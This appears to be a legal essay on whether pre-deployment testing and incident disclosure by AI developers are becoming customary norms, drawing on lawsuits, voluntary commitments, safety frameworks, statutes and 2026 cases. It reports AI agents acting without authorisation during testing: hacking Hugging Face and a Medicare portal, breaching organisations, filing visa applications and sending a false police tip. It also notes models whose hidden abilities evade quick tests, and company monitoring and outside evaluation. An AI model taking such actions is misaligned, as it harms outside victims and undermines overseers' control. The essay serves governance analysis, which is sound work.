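Written safety policies raise a similar difficulty. American courts often let a jury hear evidence that a company broke its own rules, but they generally do not treat those rules as the legal standard. Otherwise, a company whose rules were stricter than the law required would be liable where a company with no policy was not. The distinction is sound, but lawyers who advise developers will know that jurors may not follow it.

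Ramakrishnan's more serious worry is that the threat of liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society depends on them to find. A test that reveals a danger also creates a record that the company knew of it. He therefore considers liability after the event inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, and he calls for regulation under which public institutions or neutral experts check developers' work in advance.

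Legal scholars disagree about how these pressures change custom. James Gibson argued in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (2008) that uncertainty about the standard leads cautious firms to do more than the law requires. Their caution becomes common practice, courts then treat it as the norm, and the standard rises without anyone deciding to raise it. Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein, in *Torts and Innovation* (2008), stressed that a company loses the protection of custom when it replaces a customary precaution with a better one. On their view, the law can therefore keep an industry using outdated methods. Both effects could occur among AI developers, who might keep adding familiar kinds of tests while hesitating to replace them.

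### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its testing of experimental models, after agents running on those models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In the opening account of its case, the state relies on a general duty to develop models safely and on what OpenAI had said about itself, rather than on industry custom (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, 2026).

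The state says that AI companies, "like any business", have a general duty to develop their products safely, transparently and in accordance with law. At a press conference quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta said the same rule applies whether the product is a car or a toy: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". The complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

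The allegations about OpenAI's own statements are more specific. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain the models. The state says these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI also broke its internal policies. For this part of the case, a court would mainly compare OpenAI's conduct with its statements, and what other developers did would matter little.

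The state's two legal claims fit that approach. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second is for public nuisance, a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, a comparison similar to Hand's formula. It wants injunctions, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a $2,500 penalty against each defendant for each proven violation.

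If the claim about assurances succeeded while the claim about general safety failed, developers would have a reason to promise less, because a company that said nothing about its testing would have made no misleading statement about it. State AI statutes that require large developers to publish their safety frameworks partly prevent this silence.

OpenAI has come closer than the state to invoking the rest of the industry. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He was speaking to the press, not making a legal defence. In a negligence case, the argument would be weak under *The T.J. Hooper* if it meant that nobody took better precautions. It would be stronger if OpenAI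 could show that no better precautions existed, since Hand blamed the tug company for not having a device it could have bought.

The two possibilities will be harder to separate in a case against most of the leading American developers. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, under the same California law. A judge who wanted to measure one defendant against common practice would have to use the practice of the others, whom the groups also accuse. No court has yet ruled on the merits of either complaint.

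## Pre-deployment testing at AI companies

A judge who wanted to know how frontier developers customarily test their models could begin with the public promises the companies have made about testing since 2023. Whether those promises amount to a custom depends on how far the companies keep them and what happens when a company breaks one.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies' first commitment in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* was to red-team every major new model more powerful than their existing best, using both their own staff and independent experts. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm. The companies also promised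 to publish a report on each of these models, including the safety evaluations they had done.

The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) likewise presented them as steps to take while the administration worked on regulation. The signers apparently wanted a rule and expected the government to supply one, which is close to what Lepard requires for a custom to begin. They did not need to believe that a custom already required red-teaming. But a company that promises to do something until the law covers it may also think that only the law can oblige it to do so.

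In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They also pledged to withhold any model whose risks they judged unacceptable. This went further than the 2023 text, in which the companies promised to test and report but not to act on a bad result.

### What the companies adopted

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares the published frameworks. In the latest edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it counted twelve companies with a framework, so at least eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had published nothing that METR recognised as one. The frameworks had these elements in common:

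| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for changing the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
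| Testing designed to draw out the model's full capabilities | 7 |

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may appear harmless in a quick test but still help once someone gets around the refusals. A company that doesn't try to draw out this hidden ability can truthfully report that it tested the model and found no dangerous abilities.

The companies also set different schedules for testing. Naver, a Korean company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter. Google assesses a new model before its first outside release, and later versions only if they are materially more capable. Magic, a small coding company, planned a full set of dangerous-capability tests only once its models passed 50 per cent on a programming benchmark. A judge who required "virtually uniform" practice, as in the North Sea case, could find it for the general idea of testing dangerous models before release, but hardly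 for any particular test.

A company may not keep the promises in its framework. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments had kept them. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave it a point for each question where they found enough evidence to answer yes.

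The sixteen companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Wang and colleagues gave no point when they found no evidence, although a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, and the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. Some of the sixteen companies also hardly train models. A high score is ambiguous too because, as Wang and colleagues recognise, a company may have been doing the same things before it promised anything.

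Other evidence on testing itself is less encouraging. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Only three of the seven firms in the index reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

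Outside testing seems to be a practice of a few large American companies. By mid-2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) had agreed to let a US government centre evaluate models before release. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations it carried out with OpenAI and Anthropic as recently as June and September 2026. METR examined the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without their makers' involvement. The International Law Commission's test requires practice to be representative as well as consistent, so anyone claiming a worldwide custom of outside testing would have to explain why the makers of DeepSeek and Qwen don't count.

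### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and it committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which no longer contains that commitment.

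Anthropic's main justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does, and a company that slows down alone falls behind. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, added in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself "to the mast".

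Anthropic kept the tests but dropped its promise about what would follow from a bad result. Under the new policy, it still publishes reports on its models' risks and provides for outside review of them. In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened that review by letting the trust that oversees the company request it and approve the reviewers.

Bicchieri's theory fits the episode well. If Anthropic preferred to pause only if others did too, it had no reason to keep the pledge once it expected them not to. The reservation in the earlier policy supports this reading, because the company stated the condition before it had anything to gain by relying on it. But a company that had found the pledge too burdensome would give the same explanation. The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

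Føllesdal's principle of non-manipulation gives a less clear answer. Careful readers could tell from Anthropic's reservation that they shouldn't rely on the pledge. But Anthropic had a reputation as the most cautious developer, largely because of the pledge. Whether it wronged anyone depends on how far it deliberately encouraged people to overlook the condition, and an admission that the impression was easy to form doesn't establish that.

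### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Seven months later, in September 2026, companies moved in the other direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers bring outside evaluators into their companies and give them roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to this, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that some evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of tie. METR is more independent because it takes no payment for its risk assessments. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like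 access and would publish its findings.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes the terms of that access. The researchers have company laptops, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its right to block publication, though it may ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

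OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

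This sequence resembles the earlier example of the second company that publishes its test results. Amodei stated a rule and Altman said he accepted it, so on D'Amato's theory a custom could have started to form. But OpenAI's conduct supports a weaker rule, under which developers let outsiders assess them on terms that each company negotiates. If Google and Meta copy OpenAI, this weaker rule may become customary instead of the one Amodei proposed.

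President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company committed to monitoring its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and to having an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board would oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards.

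According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies". This wording comes close to accepting a practice as a standard even where no law imposes it, which is the company counterpart of *opinio juris*. But signing carried little risk, because the accord has no penalties and no duty to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Each company can also choose its own auditor and testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

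The opinion piece *Incumbent Advantage* dismisses the accord on the ground that every signatory already operated all four controls. If so, the accord recorded an existing practice. But CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, and will aim to have the board committee meet by the same day. These later commitments suggest that at least some of the companies did not already have all four controls, since a company with an auditor and an internal team would not need a deadline for getting them.

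### What the statutes and the European code require

Legislators have started to turn the voluntary frameworks into law. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Illinois approved a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how companies that sign it will meet those duties.

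| Rules | Safety framework | Testing | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Write one, publish it and comply with it | Explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of its assessments by the time it releases a new model | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish one and follow it | Assess the risks of severe harm | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one |
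| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish one and follow it | Assess the risks of severe harm | Compulsory, and the evaluator must report where the company failed to comply |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Signatories write one and publish it, at least in part | The Act requires evaluation; signatories carry out a full risk assessment before release, with state-of-the-art methods for drawing out capabilities | Signatories use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified |

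Of the four sets of rules, only the European ones come close to imposing a particular standard of testing. Signatories also agree to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, although each company defines its own risk levels. The American statutes mainly hold a company to what it has published, so a company with an undemanding framework can comply by doing very little. California's statute requires a developer to explain how it sets thresholds and how it reviews its assessments before release, but doesn't prescribe a test or a passing mark.

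Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53. Just before the statute took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, criticises this arrangement, saying that the compliance document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. A more charitable explanation is that a company that made its most ambitious policy legally enforceable would be penalised for promising more than its rivals. Either way, the statute binds Anthropic only to the compliance framework, which promises less than the voluntary policy.

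### Does a statute confirm the custom or correct it?

CSIS compared six American state bills with the European code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. The bills that imposed the strictest requirements on developers failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. New York's legislators dropped a requirement to keep high-risk models off the market. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside audits, but the final versions did not.

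This history supports the view that the statutes confirm a custom. Companies invented the safety framework, and legislators adopted it with most of its usual contents. All nine texts that CSIS compared include a published framework, an assessment of risks and steps to reduce them. California also leaves companies to design their own practices. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes the approach as trusting companies with the design and letting public bodies check their claims. Legislators who rejected the existing practice would presumably have written their own tests. The companies had also expected something like these statutes. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation arrived, and the signers of the 2026 accord thought it might make sense to codify its steps later.

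There is a good case on the other side. Companies that reliably kept their promises would not need a statute ordering them to do so, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. CSIS itself treats companies' poor marks from outside assessors as a reason to move from voluntary frameworks to law. The agreement among the nine texts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because largely the same companies, academics and campaigners helped to shape them, a process CSIS calls coevolution. And a legislature may leave something out more because of successful lobbying than because the custom doesn't cover it.

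The two views conflict less if we consider each provision separately. The largest developers already published frameworks as an established practice, so a duty to publish one codifies that practice. A duty to comply with the framework adds enforcement to a norm that companies acknowledged but did not always follow. Illinois's compulsory audit is a new duty, because only some developers had given outsiders access, and on varying terms. None of these American statutes codifies a duty to hold back a dangerous model, although nine of the twelve companies in METR's comparison had written conditions for doing so into their frameworks.

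Once a statute applies, the practice it covers also becomes poor evidence of custom, as the treaty parties' boundaries were in the North Sea case. A framework that a company publishes to comply with SB 53 is weak evidence of what the company feels obliged to do. What it does beyond the statute's requirements is better evidence. If Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy stricter than its compliance document for several years, the older norm has probably survived. If its lawyers gradually weaken the policy until it matches the compliance document, the law may have displaced the norm, as the fine may have done in Haifa.

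Codification also raises a question of fairness. *Incumbent Advantage* argues that if legislators adopt the accord's four controls, the six signatories will have written rules they already satisfy, while smaller competitors will have to pay to catch up. People have long worried that custom lets those whose practice counts most make rules to suit themselves. That worry applies less to the statutes than to the accord, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. But the large companies have also benefited by keeping control of the standard that the law will hold them to.

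Dean Ball, a policy analyst, defends that control by arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical rules, but she doesn't think companies should either. She points to accounting, where an expert body sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees it.

### Who departs, and what they say

The predictions in the table at the end of the section on combined accounts depend heavily on how companies explain their lapses. Gallagher describes three cases besides Anthropic's.

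In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework required models with this classification to have safeguards against misalignment, the pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

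The same month, Google released an upgraded version of its Deep Think mode. It scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google's framework calls for a new assessment after a material increase in performance. When asked about this, a spokesperson first said that the upgrade ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the model's existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the company added that it had run additional safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the upgrade, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model.

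xAI had set itself a numerical limit in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied at least half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. The company's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

The three companies relied on an ambiguity, an earlier evaluation and an exception. None claimed that it was free to release a model without testing it or to ignore the results. Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, excuses of this kind confirm a rule even if they are bad, so Hart's followers can count all three as evidence of a norm. A justification-based theorist has to ask whether the excuses are sound. xAI's seems poor, because the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when the model writes and runs code.

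It is harder to say which norm the excuses confirm. Critics held each company to its own published framework, so they could have been enforcing a rule that developers must test dangerous models before release, or only the much more general rule that a business should do what it says it will do. To tell these apart, we would need to know how people react when a developer that has promised nothing releases an untested model. Google's second answer is the best evidence for a norm specific to testing. If its only duty had been to follow its framework, its first answer, that the framework required nothing new, would have been enough. But Google also mentioned further tests, apparently because it thought people would want to hear about them.

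The critics in these cases were campaigners and independent writers. Gallagher mentions no rival company among them, although a rival might have gained customers by objecting. Competitors may have kept quiet because their own records were open to criticism or because their lawyers advised it, but their silence leaves some doubt about whether developers hold one another to a standard of testing. Gallagher also covers only departures from promised testing, so we can't tell from her account how many releases went through the tests as promised, without incident.

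Anthropic's change of policy was different because the company announced that it was withdrawing its pledge to pause and gave its reasons, without denying a breach or claiming an exception. Some people still criticised it, so they didn't regard the pledge as an ordinary policy that a company may change at will. But a rule that a company must pause even if its competitors don't now has little support in practice. Its moral basis is also disputed, since a company could reasonably say that the duty should fall on all developers. A rule to test has more support on every account of how customary norms form. Testing burdens a company far less than pausing, and much of the danger falls on strangers who can't protect themselves by choosing another supplier.

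### When a test delays a release

Pre-deployment testing could be a ritual if it never delays a release. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model could find weaknesses in software, and gave access only to a limited group of vetted organisations. CSIS notes that the decision was consistent with the pledge companies made in Seoul. Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause two months earlier, so in this respect its conduct was stricter than its policy.

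The restriction presumably cost Anthropic sales, and conduct against a company's interests is better evidence that it feels obliged. But self-interest could explain much of it. A company whose model helped criminals break into hospitals or banks would face lawsuits and perhaps harsh legislation, and it could still earn money from the vetted organisations. One decision by one developer is also very little practice from which to infer a custom. The evidence would be much better if a competitor with an equally capable model held it back for the same reason, or if other developers blamed the competitor for releasing it. CSIS thinks that another company might well have decided differently, and no authority could have compelled Anthropic to decide as it did.

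The federal government considered requiring a review before such models are released. In June it instead issued an order allowing companies to voluntarily give officials early access.

The prospect of delay can also bias the tests. Under Anthropic's original policy, the company could have been forced into an expensive pause if it found that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. The stricter the promised consequence, the more a company stands to gain from a test that finds nothing. Outside evaluators who can publish without permission are harder to influence in this way. METR's researchers can report that a model is dangerous even if Anthropic disagrees, but Anthropic still decides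 whether to release the model.

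## Incident disclosure by AI companies

Outsiders can often repeat a safety test on a released model, but they seldom learn of an incident that a company keeps to itself. The public record therefore contains only incidents that a company chose to reveal or somebody else noticed. That record grew quickly in 2026. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. Each concerned AI agents that did something unauthorised during training or evaluation, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party.

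The executive thinks the real number is over 80, based on a personal tally of company reports and documented cases. The tally doesn't show that the companies hid 50 incidents, since one account can cover several, and a security vendor has some interest in a high count.

### Eight cases from 2026

The table lists the main cases roughly in the order they became public. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and press coverage of it. A dash marks information missing from the accounts cited here.

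| Case | When it happened | When the company learned of it | When it told those affected | When the public heard, and from whom | Company's explanation of the incident or the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | — | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI followed by the end of July | It happened during a cybersecurity evaluation |
| Anthropic: three organisations breached | From April | About 23 July | — | 30 July, from Anthropic | A configuration error in testing |
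| Meta | — | — | — | August, from Meta | — |
| Google: breach by a Gemini model | May | — | — | About four months later, from the press; Google then confirmed it | — |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, from Australia's prime minister | Staff saw it as a technical matter |
| OpenAI: New South Wales government | About the start of October | — | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | — |
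| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | About 28 September | 5–9 October | 9 October, from the police, then Anthropic | An automated testing process |
| Anthropic: 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October, from officials and Anthropic | Anthropic meant the model to use a practice form |

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* covers the July disclosure, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* gives the company's explanation. It is less certain when Anthropic noticed. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, asks whether anyone at Anthropic or its evaluation partner Irregular saw anything odd before 23 July, which suggests that Anthropic dated its discovery to about then.

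The Medicare case has the fullest record because an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The team said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or credentials. The agency's staff read the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after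 OpenAI sent the email.

How quickly a company discovers an incident depends on how well it monitors its agents and how thoroughly it searches old logs, but how soon it then discloses the incident is mostly its own choice. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to send the email, or 83 in all by Australian dates. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and between 7 and 11 more to tell the police, or 79 to 83 in all. The totals are almost the same, but OpenAI knew about its incident for at least two and a half times as long as Anthropic did before telling the victim.

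Published figures often blur the difference between slow detection and slow reporting. TechRadar's article compares figures that measure different things: 72 days to detection for Philadelphia, 84 days to notification for Australia and roughly four months to public confirmation for Google. The Philadelphia police objected to the whole delay, "in detecting and reporting", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A victim may reasonably care only about the total, but better monitoring shortens only the time to detection. A company that detects an incident and then waits needs a reason to disclose it.

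### A regularity or a reaction to exposure

The first disclosure came from a victim, Hugging Face, which announced that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. It then reviewed its earlier runs and found the Medicare breach, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced. The press reported Google's incident before Google confirmed it. The Philadelphia police published their case on the morning of 9 October, and Anthropic published its own report later that day (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Someone who shares Goldsmith and Posner's scepticism about custom could say that these companies disclosed what others were about to disclose for them.

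That explanation fits two of the cases badly, because in each the company told a victim that could easily have remained unaware. Nothing in the published correspondence suggests that anyone at Services Australia had noticed a breach before OpenAI wrote to the agency. The State Department had received 20 incomplete visa applications and processed none of them, so it might never have connected them with Anthropic.

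Self-interest could still explain much of this. After July, journalists and members of Congress were looking for more incidents, and any employee who knew of one could have told them. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out a serious known problem. A company in that position may disclose an incident early because it expects the incident to become public eventually.

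Hart's followers have better evidence of criticism here than they had for testing. The police called Anthropic's delay "unacceptable", and Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar pointed out that OpenAI had published a full technical report on its own incident on 26 August, thus using one developer's conduct as a standard for another. Most of these critics are governments and victims, though. As with testing, there is little sign of developers criticising one another for keeping quiet. TechRadar's count also includes only four developers, all American. The others may have had no incidents, or may not have disclosed them.

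Roberts would compare the rules that might fit the record. The rule "tell those affected soon after discovering an incident" fits Anthropic's October cases fairly well and the New South Wales case very well. The rule "tell them when they are about to find out anyway" fits Google's conduct better. Neither rule fits the Medicare email well, because OpenAI wrote without being forced to but waited at least 29 days. The first rule is better in principle, but with so few cases and so many missing dates, an interpreter could hardly claim that it fits the record better. Kirgis would require less practice because the conduct is harmful, and would look more closely at whether the companies accept a duty.

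On the justification-based account, the case for telling the victim is strong and doesn't depend on how common the practice is. Services Australia's staff confirmed the flaw in the portal five days after OpenAI's email and began to repair it. For at least 29 days before that, OpenAI knew about a weakness that the agency did not, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Føllesdal's principle of non-manipulation adds little, because the agency had no dealings with OpenAI's agent and had formed no expectations about it. The duty seems to arise because OpenAI caused the problem and was the only party able to warn of it.

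OpenAI may have thought it was following an existing custom. Its email reported a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, as researchers do when they privately tell a vendor about a flaw. The norms of vulnerability disclosure allow some delay while the researcher checks the finding. But those norms developed for people who discover a weakness, and OpenAI's agent had used one to take data. Australian politicians treated the company as the intruder and expected it to contact the government directly. Postema would see this as an argument over which norm covers the case, and the politicians have the stronger argument, because a victim needs to know about the intrusion as well as the vulnerability that allowed it.

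### OpenAI's apology in Sydney

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, adding that the company had learnt to inform people even when its information was incomplete. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he used much the same words when a member asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers. He explained that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He was therefore conceding that OpenAI had told the wrong people and had told them late.

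This looks like acceptance of a norm, which OpenAI helped to establish by apologising for breaking it. Kwon said what the company should have done and didn't claim that it was free to wait. He also said it had been trying to find "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". This suggests that OpenAI didn't regard disclosure purely as a favour, but knew of no settled custom to follow. It seems to have thought in August that it owed Australia something, without knowing what.

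Fear of a penalty could also explain the apology. The Australian government had set up a taskforce and was considering new regulation, and OpenAI wanted to keep doing business there. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations". A company that only wanted to avoid punishment would be unlikely to support such a requirement, unless it already expected a statute and wanted its rivals bound by it too.

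Hart would not insist on choosing. He thought that people could accept a rule for many reasons, including calculation, provided that they used it as a standard. The motive still affects what a company will do once nobody is watching, and several kinds of evidence could help to separate fear from acceptance:

- OpenAI finds that an agent has entered the system of a small firm with no parliament behind it. Fear gives it much less reason to speak.
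- A statute fixes a threshold, and an incident falls just below it. A company that accepts the norm tells the victim anyway.
- Internal messages from the weeks between 12 August and 10 September become public, perhaps through California's suit. They might show staff discussing what they owed Services Australia, or only who would find out.
- A rival conceals an incident and OpenAI criticises it on principle, although its own record makes that uncomfortable.

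The notice to New South Wales is weaker evidence than it first seems. Kwon said OpenAI could alert the state within 48 hours because it now monitors training runs in real time. But the notice came within about two weeks of Albanese's announcement, when another late notice would have been extremely damaging. Equally prompt notice to an obscure company two years from now would be much stronger evidence.

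Anthropic has spoken of duty more directly. When it published a report on people misusing Claude, WDBO reported it as saying "we believe we have a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse". The culprits were outsiders, including spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups, and Anthropic could present itself as having caught them. Publishing the October report on its own models risked more damage to Anthropic, which makes that report better evidence, even though Anthropic played down the incidents as having "minimal real-world impact".

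### The White House demand

On 9 October, the day of Anthropic's report, the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and act quickly to repair the harm. President Trump had just created this unit to oversee AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". According to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report that draws on Axios, the unit described these requirements as a national security obligation and warned that it would not tolerate late reports.

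The statement set out no penalty and no way of checking compliance, according to that report and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The accounts of the statement also name no statute that authorises the demand. An American executive body normally needs a law or a contract to impose a duty on a private company, and the White House accord that six companies had signed ten days earlier was voluntary. On this evidence, the demand binds developers through criticism rather than law. The federal government is an unusually powerful critic, however, because it can investigate a developer or stop buying from it.

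Levine's theory of words that create obligations fits this case quite well. The unit said "must" without evident authority to impose a requirement, and the requirement will become binding only if developers act on it and others cite it against those who don't. A practice-based theorist should be careful about counting such compliance as custom, because Goldsmith and Posner would call it coercion if companies report only out of fear of the White House.

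Within a week, the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that this is broader than the technical guidance three agencies published the next day.

### What counts as an incident

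That guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), comes from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its definitions may matter more than its advice, because companies can't share a norm of disclosing incidents while each decides for itself what an incident is.

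A *control incident* occurs when AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A *near-miss* is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

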